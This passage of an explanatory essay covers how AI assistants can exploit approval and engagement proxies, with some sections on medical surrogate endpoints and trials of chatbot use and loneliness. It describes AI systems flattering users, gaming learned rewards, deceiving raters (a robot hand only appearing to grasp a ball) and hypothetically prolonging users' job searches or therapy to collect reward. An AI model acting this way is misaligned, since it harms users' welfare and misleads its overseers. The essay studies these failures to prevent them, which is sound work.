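Flattering every time would get the most approval, even though it would make welfare worse. Average approval would rise from about 0.5 to 2, while average welfare would fall from about 0.5 to −1. Yet the correlation between approval and welfare across the old version's replies is 0.83, which most evaluators would find reassuring.

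The remedy is to penalise the new version for behaving in ways the old one rarely did. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each kind of reply, divide its share under the new version by its share under the old one. Average these ratios over the new version's replies and subtract 1. Always giving good replies yields 1 ÷ 0.495 − 1, or about 1. Always flattering yields 1 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 99. They then prove a lower limit on how much the true value improves:

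welfare gain ÷ σ_w ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [approval gain ÷ σ_a − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation under the old version, and σ_w and σ_a are the standard deviations of welfare and approval, both about 0.52 in the example. For a version that always gives good replies, the formula guarantees a welfare gain of at least 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.52. For the version that always flatters, it guarantees only that the welfare loss is at most 1.63.

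Developers can't maximise welfare directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising approval minus a penalty of σ_a × √(1 − r²) × √χ². After the penalty, the old version scores 0.52, constant flattery −0.84 and consistently good replies 0.71. A mixture that flatters in 5% to 6% of replies and gives good ones otherwise scores highest. Average welfare under that mixture is about 0.89, much better than before, but the mixture flatters more than the old version did, so the penalty limits exploitation of the proxy without eliminating it.

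The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, so an evaluator has to estimate the correlation by measuring welfare for at least some of the old version's users. A small sample can be badly misleading. A follow-up of 100 conversations has about a 37% chance of including no flattering reply, in which case approval and welfare would appear to match perfectly and the formula would give a penalty of zero. The theorem also gives no guarantee about behaviour that the old version never showed, such as a form of persuasion that no earlier model used.

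### What the experiments add

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had already measured the effect in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Neth compares their curves to the pattern in his example, where true quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues. To limit the damage, Coste and colleagues later trained against several reward models at once, which helps only if the models don't all omit the same thing, and Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proposed stopping optimisation early.

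Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, and insulin treatment for diabetes, and on a language model trained on human preferences. For the language model, they followed Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The figures below are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
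|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

In every task, free optimisation did much worse than the base policy, while penalised optimisation did better than the base policy by amounts that varied a lot. In traffic and insulin treatment, penalised optimisation did almost as well as training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions, it achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

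An evaluator's own results might be worse than those in the table, for two reasons. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, and choosing that strength requires the true reward, which evaluators don't have. The "true" reward for the language model was itself a learned model. They found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation, so they didn't train on it.

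Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, the KL divergence, which grows much more slowly than χ² as behaviour becomes unusual. For constant flattery in the example, KL would be about 4.6, compared with 99 for χ². With the language model, χ² gave a slightly higher median than KL (16.94 against 16.81) and more consistent runs. Both medians were far above the 9.16 reached without a penalty, so using a penalty mattered more than which one was used.

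The insulin task exposed a different weakness in the usual penalty, which compares a system's actions with the base policy's in each situation but ignores which situations the system reaches. The proxy put too much weight on saving money on insulin. A system that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it by this measure, but patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the situations reached. The two approaches are equivalent for single replies, but the researchers expect the difference to matter once developers train assistants on whole conversations, where slightly more agreement in each reply could gradually lead a user into a situation that no single reply would have caused.

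### Steps mistaken for goals

A proxy can also fail because people reward progress toward a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to be healthy. Her choice alone doesn't show whether an assistant should cook more vegetables or look for a healthier ice cream.

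In Marklund and colleagues' model, *reward* is how good a state is in itself, and *value* also counts what the state is likely to lead to. A learned reward *conflates* the two if it is, up to scale, a blend of them. Their three-state example shows that a small amount of conflation can produce the worst possible outcome, although it might seem harmless or even useful to encourage the system to go where people think it should go.

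Their states are abstract, but a job-search assistant has the same structure. Using invented numbers, suppose an ordinary week is worth 0 to the user. After 50 ordinary weeks on average, the user needs a new job and spends a week searching, which is unpleasant and worth −1. If the assistant helps them finish the search, they get the new job the next week, that week is worth 100, and ordinary weeks then resume. The assistant could instead keep the search going indefinitely.

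If the user finishes the search, each 52-week cycle is worth 99, or about 1.9 per week. If the search is dragged out, every week is worth −1. Suppose the reward's designers still give 100 points for a new job but also give 5 for a week of searching, because it is progress towards a job. Finishing then earns 105 points per cycle, or about 2 per week, while searching forever earns 5 per week. An assistant that maximises the points will keep the user searching. Any credit above about 2 points for a week of searching would have the same effect.

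A reward-learning method can produce those 5 points without anyone choosing them. Standard methods for learning a reward from human choices assume that people compare two short clips of behaviour by what happens within them, but people also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. In the example, a week of searching has a value of about 95 relative to an ordinary week, because a new job comes next, and the week with the new job has a value of about 98. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, a standard method with unlimited data learns value instead of reward. It would then treat looking for a job as almost as good as getting one. A blend of reward and value needs only about 6% value to give a week of searching its 5 points.

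This has happened in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe agents that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent paced under the window where a suspect was hiding. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal.

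Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI is rewarded in training for each short success, it gets the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever, because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward. A company that noticed this fault could correct it, but the AI might then settle on some other intermediate step.

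According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the real goal can't be reached often and some step towards it is easy to repeat but has little value in itself. Many of the goals people bring to an assistant fit this description, such as recovering from an illness or making up with a friend. Engagement measures increase the danger because they rise with every conversation about the problem and stop rising when the user no longer needs help.

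The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems. The games are evidence for the mechanism, but the therapist example is only a thought experiment. One possible fix is to stop assuming that people judge only what is in the clip. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that fits two quantities to people's choices, the reward for what happened and the value of where it ended, so that only the reward goes into the objective. An evaluator can do something similar in the weight formula by crediting a step only for the outcomes it leads to.

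### Raters with false beliefs

People can also misjudge what an AI system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters watching a video thought it was holding the ball and rewarded it, which encouraged the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites work in which language models misled people who had too little time or knowledge to check answers and code.

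One approach is to interpret a rater's feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. In this model, the true worth of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about it. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but calculated with the features the rater believes are there.

Suppose a man asks whether two medicines are safe together, and he values a correct answer at 3 and a friendly one at 1. He gives a curt, correct reply a score of 3. He gives a friendly, wrong reply a score of 4 because he thinks it is also correct. A system that matches his scores to the replies' actual features will estimate the value of correctness at 3 and friendliness at 4, so it will rank friendly, wrong replies above curt, correct ones. A system that also accounts for his mistaken belief can attribute the 4 to correctness and friendliness together, and so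 recover the value he actually places on friendliness, 1, from the same scores.

This can work only if raters' beliefs vary in the right ways. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater scores four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the rater believes that none of the blocks has such a flaw, the scores don't show how much the rater minds security flaws. A rater who liked security flaws could have given the same scores. If the developer adds a block with a flaw that the rater notices, the developer can recover the rater's values, even though the rater still misses the first one. A developer who collects ratings could therefore include some replies with mistakes that raters are certain to notice.

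But this approach requires knowing which features matter to raters and what they believed about each reply. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large pretrained models to approximate this, but only as a direction for future experiments. A developer that could reliably detect when users wrongly believe an answer is correct would probably do better to correct the answer.

### Users who don't endorse what they do

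*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) studies users whose impulses differ from their considered preferences. Such users may know what they are doing and wish they would stop, so better information wouldn't help them. A platform that observes only behaviour can mistake their impulses for preferences, and engagement can then rise while welfare falls.

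In an invented example, a user talks to an assistant for 10 minutes each evening and, on reflection, values those minutes at 5 units in total. The developer then releases a version that ends each reply with a tempting question, and the user stays for another 20 minutes. On reflection, the user values each extra minute at −0.2 units because of lost sleep and unfinished chores. Engagement has tripled from 10 minutes to 30, but welfare has fallen from 5 units to 1.

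Return visits wouldn't reveal the problem. An evening with the assistant is still worth 1 unit more than an evening without it, so even on reflection the user has reason to open the app again the next day. The whole evening becomes a net loss only when the extra time exceeds 25 minutes, and a thoughtful user might then delete the app. Until that point, each extra minute makes the user worse off, while every engagement figure stays the same or improves.

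The log would have looked the same if the extra 20 minutes had been useful. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the moment of use. They could get it by asking users the next day how long they would have liked to stay, or by letting users set a limit in advance and seeing whether they do. Both methods assume that a user's considered preference is a better guide to welfare than their choice in the moment. A desire theorist who gives priority to informed desires would agree, but a hedonist would also want to know how much the user enjoyed those 20 minutes.

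## What public health has learned from testing its proxies

Medical researchers have been checking proxies against outcomes for decades. Patients want to live longer and feel better, but a trial that waits for deaths or strokes can take thousands of people and several years. Researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome patients care about. For some surrogates, they later ran the long trials too, and doctors then had to decide how much to trust the surrogate.

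### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra beats of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out their plausible explanation. A ventricle that contracts before it has filled pumps too little blood, and extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the circulation. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so these drugs seemed likely to save lives.

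The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited 2,309 people who had at least six extra beats an hour after a heart attack but few or no symptoms. They tried each patient on up to three drugs, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 75% of patients. They then randomly assigned only those patients to the drug or a placebo. This gave the proxy a favourable test, because a drug had already improved it in everyone they randomized.

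The trial's safety board reviewed the interim results in April 1989 and found, "to its surprise", as the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* puts it, that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died. In the placebo group, 22 of 725 had died. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks down the deaths over an average of ten months:

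| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about five extra deaths for every hundred patients treated. Most of them came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, angina, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so adding those measures to the proxy wouldn't have revealed the harm either. The researchers could not explain why the drugs increased deaths.

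Doctors soon gave less weight to suppressing extra beats. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, report that sales of the class of drugs that includes flecainide and encainide dropped by 75% after the trial. The researchers then tested the third drug, moricizine, in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, and stopped that trial too because of excess deaths early in treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

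The original researchers said they didn't know whether the result applied to other kinds of patient, and this is still disputed. Flecainide now carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that warning but argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not study.

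People also disagree about how many patients the drugs killed outside the trial. The writer Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that the toll was comparable to that of a war. Anderson, Pratt and their co-authors looked for between 6,000 and 25,000 extra deaths a year in US figures and found no sign of them. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no rise when sales peaked. But they also found that the new drugs hadn't enlarged the market. If the new drugs mostly replaced older ones with similar risks, the national figures wouldn't show a rise even if all of these drugs, old and new, were harmful. The trial compared the drugs with placebo, so its result doesn't depend on the national figures.

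Financial interests may have strengthened the original belief. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that industry sponsorship caused massive bias in the case.

### How every step can be positive and the total negative

The same year as the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid surrogate. On his criterion, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this through four conditions:

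- the treatment changes the surrogate
- the treatment changes the true outcome
- the surrogate predicts the true outcome
- among patients with the same level of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. Suppose that, among patients who end a trial with the same blood pressure, 4% of those on a drug have strokes, compared with 2% of those on placebo. The drug then seems to cause strokes in some way that blood pressure doesn't capture.

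A single trial can't show with much certainty whether this condition holds. A small trial might miss a real difference between treated and untreated patients with equal blood pressure. Those patients may also differ in other ways, because randomisation makes the groups alike at the start but not after the drug has changed blood pressure. For example, someone who reached a low pressure without the drug may have been healthier to begin with.

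Extra beats satisfied the third condition, since patients with more of them died more often. But even when a better surrogate is good for people, a treatment that improves the surrogate may not be good for them. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

One way it can happen is through a side effect. If suppressing extra beats prevents one death per hundred patients but the drug causes six deaths in some other way, there are five more deaths overall. The paradox can also arise without any side effect, as in this invented example. An update to an assistant changes how many hours a week users spend with friends, and more time with friends is good for every user:

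| Users | Share | Change in weekly hours with friends | Welfare per extra hour | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 80% | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Isolated | 20% | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | | +0.6 | | −0.12 |

On average, users spend more time with friends but are worse off, because the update adds hours for users who benefit little from them and takes hours away from isolated users, who benefit a lot. An evaluator who checked only the average change in hours and whether more hours help would release the update. Reporting the change separately for isolated users would reveal the problem, but the evaluator could do this only if they had thought isolation might matter and had measured it.

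### Blood pressure across many trials

Researchers can get much better evidence by comparing the results of many trials. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* says that validation should establish two kinds of association. At the *individual level*, people with better surrogate measurements have better outcomes. At the *trial level*, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. People with fewer extra heartbeats had better outcomes, but treatments that reduced extra heartbeats did not improve outcomes when researchers tested them.

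Blood pressure passes both tests. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled the records of 344,716 people from 48 randomised trials. Over a median of about four years, 42,324 of them had a major cardiovascular event, meaning a stroke, a heart attack or other ischaemic heart disease, or serious heart failure. Treatment reduced the risk of such an event by about 10% for every 5 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) it took off systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading. Risk fell proportionally more in trials that lowered pressure more.

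The trials also corrected a misleading correlation. Some earlier non-randomised studies had found more cardiovascular events at low blood pressures as well as at high ones, and doctors worried that treatment could lower pressure too far. Adler and colleagues found no such pattern, even among the more than 16,000 participants who started below 120 mm Hg. Illness can lower blood pressure, which may explain why people with low readings did badly in the earlier studies. Trusting this correlation would have led doctors to underestimate the value of improving the proxy, whereas with extra beats, trusting a correlation had led them to overestimate it.

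The result led Adler and colleagues to argue that doctors should change how they use blood pressure, choosing patients by their overall cardiovascular risk and lowering blood pressure as a means of reducing it. Guidelines in England did not recommend drugs for people without cardiovascular disease whose systolic pressure was below 140 mm Hg. In the trials, a reduction of 5 mm Hg lowered the risk of cardiovascular events by about the same proportion below that line as above it. The absolute benefit is greater for people at higher risk, since a 10% reduction prevents 4 events per thousand people if 40 were expected, but only 0.5 if 5 were expected. Adler and colleagues didn't examine the harms of treatment, which a doctor would have to weigh against the benefit.

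The strength of the link also depends on the outcome. The same 5 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure lowered the risk of stroke by 13% but the risk of death from cardiovascular disease by only 5%. An evaluator who calls a proxy "validated" should therefore say which outcome it predicts.

A surrogate that is reliable on average can still mispredict the result of a single trial. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, plotted the reduction in strokes against the reduction in blood pressure for 18 trials. They then calculated the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would predict, with 95% confidence, a benefit in a new trial. For systolic pressure and stroke, it was 7.1 mm Hg, assuming that a tenth of the variation in measured reductions was noise.

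The trials available to Adler and colleagues lowered blood pressure by an average of 6.3 mm Hg, which is below this threshold. The two analyses included different trials, but the comparison suggests that even in a well-studied field, a typical drug may not lower blood pressure enough to predict its effect on strokes with confidence. No threshold could be calculated for deaths from all causes.

Statisticians also report the trial-level R², which is the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the surrogate. Lassere and colleagues put it at 0.41 for systolic pressure and stroke. *Assessment of Nonfatal Bleeding Events as a Surrogate for Mortality* counts a surrogate as strong only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is above 0.72. Systolic pressure would fail that test for stroke, although researchers often treat blood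 pressure as the best surrogate they have. Noisy measurements can lower R², and Lassere and colleagues found that the threshold was less sensitive to this problem. Even so, an evaluator predicting welfare from approval should probably expect a looser relationship than the one between blood pressure and stroke.

To validate approval in this way, a developer would need a series of randomised comparisons between versions, each measuring both approval and later welfare. Each comparison would supply only one point on the graph, however many ratings it included.

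Many surrogates in use have weaker support. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes the report of a trial whose main endpoint was a 30% reduction in parathyroid hormone. The researchers admitted that no published data specifically documented a clinical benefit from such a reduction. They relied on observational studies in which people with very high levels of the hormone had more deaths and fractures. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats rested on the same kind of evidence before 1989.

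The evidence for blood pressure as a proxy comes from drugs that work in different ways, so the benefit is less likely to depend on some other effect of one drug. It is harder to know whether the link holds for treatments that aren't drugs. *Does renal denervation require cardiovascular outcome-driven data?* considers a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disrupting nerves to the kidneys. Using blood pressure as the endpoint would allow smaller and shorter trials, but shorter trials are less likely to detect harm. AI developers face a similar question whenever a new training method raises user approval in a new way, because the link between approval and welfare may not hold for that method.

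### COVID-19 cases and severe illness

A proxy can also lose its value because the world changes. From September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that communities track weekly new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people and the percentage of laboratory tests that were positive. The CDC used these numbers in its advice on masks, and schools and employers used them in their own decisions. Case counts were a reasonable warning of severe illness when few people had any immunity.

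In February 2022, CDC introduced COVID-19 Community Levels, which gave most of the weight to hospital admissions and the share of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. CDC's *Science Brief* (2022) explains that vaccination and past infection had made severe illness less likely, treatments had improved, and the dominant Omicron variant was less virulent. An infection was therefore more likely to be mild or cause no symptoms.

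The new system kept a smaller role for cases. A county with 12 weekly admissions per 100,000 people and 8% of its beds occupied by COVID-19 patients would be at the medium level if it had 150 new cases per 100,000. With 250, its level would be high, and CDC would recommend that everyone wear a mask in indoor public places. The agency kept cases in the formula because they rise before admissions do. It considered deaths but left them out because they come late and are too few in small counties to give a stable weekly rate.

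The change combined a new belief with a new statement of the goal. CDC's *Interpretive Summary for February 25, 2022* (2022) says that the agency could not prevent all cases but could still limit the spread and protect people at high risk of severe illness. Someone who also wanted to avoid mild infections, or the lasting symptoms that can follow them, could accept CDC's claims about severity and still want to give cases more weight. That disagreement was partly about which outcomes mattered, so the evidence on severity couldn't settle it.

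CDC tested the new levels on data from March 2021 to January 2022. It compared pairs of counties at different levels and measured how often the county at the higher level had the worse outcome three weeks later. Random guessing would pick the correct county half the time.

| Outcome three weeks later | Old transmission levels | New Community Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, and COVID-19 patients in ordinary and intensive care beds | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
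| Deaths | 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

Some of the improvement in the top row is unsurprising, because admissions and occupied beds were now part of both the predictor and the outcome. Deaths are a more independent test, and the gain in predicting them was small. CDC also chose its thresholds using the same data, nearly all of it from before or during the early Omicron wave, so the figures may overstate how well the levels would predict later waves.

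*The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy*, 2 Minute Medicine's summary of a study of CDC's community levels, says that such measures need better evaluation frameworks to make them more transparent. Hospital admissions are an imperfect proxy for severe illness, since hospitals count patients who test positive while being treated for something else. CDC acknowledged this, but argued that such patients still add to the strain on hospitals because they need isolation. It also warned that a low level didn't mean the virus had stopped circulating, which matters most to people with weak immune systems.

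In May 2023 the agency went further and made hospital admissions its main indicator for guiding decisions. It stopped collecting total case counts and discontinued the Community Levels. Silk, Scobie and colleagues (2023) explain in *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* that legal authority to collect some of the data was ending with the emergency. They also say that case counts had become less representative of infections, because laboratories were doing fewer tests and people were testing at home. Weekly laboratory tests had fallen from a peak of about 17.4 million in January 2022 to under 1 million.

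By then, case counts added little to the information officials already had from hospital admissions. CDC found that in any week since April 2022, fewer than 1% of counties would have had a different level if the level had been based on admissions alone. For early warning, the agency turned to emergency department visits and the percentage of positive tests in a network of about 450 laboratories.

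Milder illness lowers the number of hospital admissions per recorded case, while less testing raises it, so the two changes can cancel out. In an invented example, 1,000 infections at first lead to 40 admissions, and laboratories record 500 of the infections, which gives 8 admissions per 100 recorded cases. Later, immunity reduces admissions to 10 per 1,000 infections, but laboratories record only 125 of them. The ratio is still 8 per 100, although each infection is a quarter as dangerous. A neighbouring county with the same infections and admissions, but where more people get tested and laboratories record 250 cases, has a ratio of 4 per 100. A stable ratio can therefore hide large changes, and a difference between places may reflect only who gets tested. Something similar can happen to approval ratings if the kind of user who clicks thumbs-up changes.

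### Combining several short-term measures

A single early measure may not capture everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that recorded the short-term measures but hasn't run long enough to observe the outcome. The other follows people long enough to record both the measures and the outcome, and doesn't need to include the treatment.

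An evaluator could apply it to an assistant as follows, again with invented numbers. From users they have followed for a year, they estimate that

predicted welfare = 0.1 × approval + 0.5 × weekly hours with friends − 0.02 × daily minutes with the assistant + a constant

In a short randomised trial, a new version of the assistant raises approval by 2 points, reduces users' time with friends by 0.4 hours a week and adds 10 minutes of use a day. The predicted effect on welfare after a year is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. The evaluator gets this estimate without waiting a year and no longer judges the version by approval alone.

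The estimate is correct only under three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The short-term measures must together capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome, which is Prentice's last condition applied to a set of measures. And the relationship between the measures and the outcome must be the same in both sets of data.

Using several measures makes the second assumption easier to satisfy, since one may capture an effect that another misses. But if the new version gains approval by complimenting users, the formula will still predict the welfare that used to accompany approval. The formula would also miss a gradual loss of users' confidence in their own judgment, unless one of the measures reflected it. The third assumption fails when circumstances change. For COVID-19, a formula fitted to 2021 data would have overestimated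 how much severe illness followed a given number of infections in 2022.

Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a job training programme in California. With employment figures from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. This was a favourable case because early and later employment are the same kind of thing. Lassere and colleagues make a similar point about cancer research, where a common surrogate, survival without the disease getting worse, partly includes the outcome it is supposed to predict. User approval and minutes of use have much less in common with how someone's life is going a year later.

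Evaluators can look for failures in a proxy before the long-term results arrive. They might use measures from the first week to predict users' welfare after three months, then check the prediction in a follow-up. If it is badly wrong, they have reason to distrust a one-year prediction based on the same measures. Accuracy at three months would be encouraging, although some harms may take longer to appear.

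### Why people give proxies too much weight

Good evidence about how a proxy relates to an outcome helps only if people use it when they decide how much weight to give the proxy. In the pollution experiment by Fischer and colleagues, nearly everyone gave emissions too much weight, which suggests that people often don't use such evidence. The researchers worked out how much weight emissions should get from participants' answers about illness and the relationship between emissions and illness. The bias was large, and it substantially reduced expected utility in simulated policy decisions based on the participants' weights.

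Fischer and colleagues considered two other explanations. People might judge an emissions level by their best guess of how much illness it would cause, ignoring the uncertainty, or they might judge it by the worst case, which would make emissions seem more harmful than they were on average. Neither explained the answers nearly as well as a habit of relying on a general sense of how much health matters compared with money.

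An invented example shows why this habit inflates the weight. Suppose someone values going from the worst level of illness to the best three times as much as going from the highest cost to the lowest. Cutting emissions from the worst level to the best would achieve only half of that improvement in health, because illness has other causes. The full cut in emissions should therefore count for 1.5 times as much as the full saving in cost. Someone who applies the ratio of three to emissions gives them twice the weight they should have.

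Suppose a plan would achieve half of the possible cut in emissions at the full extra cost. With the correct weight, its benefit is 0.75 against a cost of 1, so the person should reject it. With the inflated weight, its benefit is 1.5, so they would accept it.

Someone who weights a proxy this way ignores how strongly it is linked to the outcome, so new evidence about the link might not change their mind. The experiment didn't test this, but the explanation its results favoured gives some reason to worry. A doctor who thought only about how much sudden death matters would have given extra heartbeats the same weight before and after the 1989 trial.

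## Randomised experiments on chatbot use and wellbeing

Only a handful of randomised trials of AI assistants have measured wellbeing, and most of those lasted a month or less. By comparison, dozens of randomised trials have tested what lowering blood pressure does for patients.

An experiment can reveal the link between a proxy and welfare only if researchers randomly vary the assistant, or how much people use it, and measure both the proxy and welfare in the same people. If one study finds that warm replies raise approval among students, and another finds that a different chatbot makes retired people lonelier, researchers cannot combine the two results to estimate how approval relates to loneliness.

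Researchers can study engagement by assigning people to use an assistant more or less. This doesn't quite match a developer's decision, because a developer increases use by changing the product so that people choose to chat for longer.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to abstain for fourteen days and 319 for one. All participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% said they used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

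Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that abstained for fourteen days than in the group that abstained for one day (p = 0.03). A fall of 0.10 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero.

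The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). In daily surveys, the number of people they interacted with rose relative to the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socialising (0.13) wasn't statistically significant, although it grew from day to day. In written answers, about 8% of the fourteen-day group described turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe, while 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

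Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological wellbeing or hours worked. A hedonist would count the fall in loneliness as a gain but would also expect it to make people feel better overall, which the trial didn't show.

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey, and the former abstainers still reported less loneliness than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). This estimate and the earlier one are too imprecise to conclude that the effect had grown. The former abstainers also reported using AI much less than the control group did. But ChatGPT's records, which 326 people agreed to share, showed no significant difference in use, though they varied so much that a real drop is possible. People who underreport their AI use might also underreport their loneliness.

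Participants knew how long they were abstaining, and someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. Zhao and colleagues had the control group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem, but participants could still easily tell one day from two weeks. More people dropped out of the control group before the final survey (26%, against 14%), although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar estimates. The sample was planned to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the 0.10 found. In a study of that size, a small effect is more likely to reach significance when chance exaggerates it, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10. The study also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded users who value it more than that.

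People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from taking a break from AI, but people who spent more time with AI each day did not. Records of daily use would therefore not have helped a company find the users who would benefit most from a break.

An abstention trial also measures the combined effect of all of a person's chatbot use, so it can't separate worthwhile minutes from regretted ones. For the user in the earlier example, whose evening chats grew from 10 minutes to 30, it couldn't isolate the effect of the extra 20 minutes. A developer deciding whether to add a feature that prolongs conversations needs to know that effect.

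### A month of assigned conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The assigned conversations increased both loneliness and depressed mood, and lowered life satisfaction. People assigned to have them also ate more dinners alone.

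Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365. The people who had the assigned conversations rated them as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. An evaluator who relied on such approval ratings would have thought the conversations were doing people good.

The comparison of ratings is weaker than the comparison of loneliness. Control participants could presumably rate personal conversations with an AI only if they had chosen to have some, so the two groups' ratings may come from different kinds of people. The effects on welfare may also be small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) calculated in the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, that 8,000 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, well below the one Zhao and colleagues found.

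It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Writing in a diary might do the same, so a third group that kept one would have helped to separate the two effects.

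People became less lonely when the American trial took AI away, and lonelier when the French trial added it. Participants in both trials knew what they had been asked to do, so a common belief that chatbots harm social life could have biased the answers in both. This makes the agreement between two different designs less reassuring than it would normally be. Such bias is a somewhat less plausible explanation for the result on dinners eaten alone, since people can count dinners more easily than they can rate their loneliness, but the dinner counts were also self-reported.

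### Relief that lasts a day

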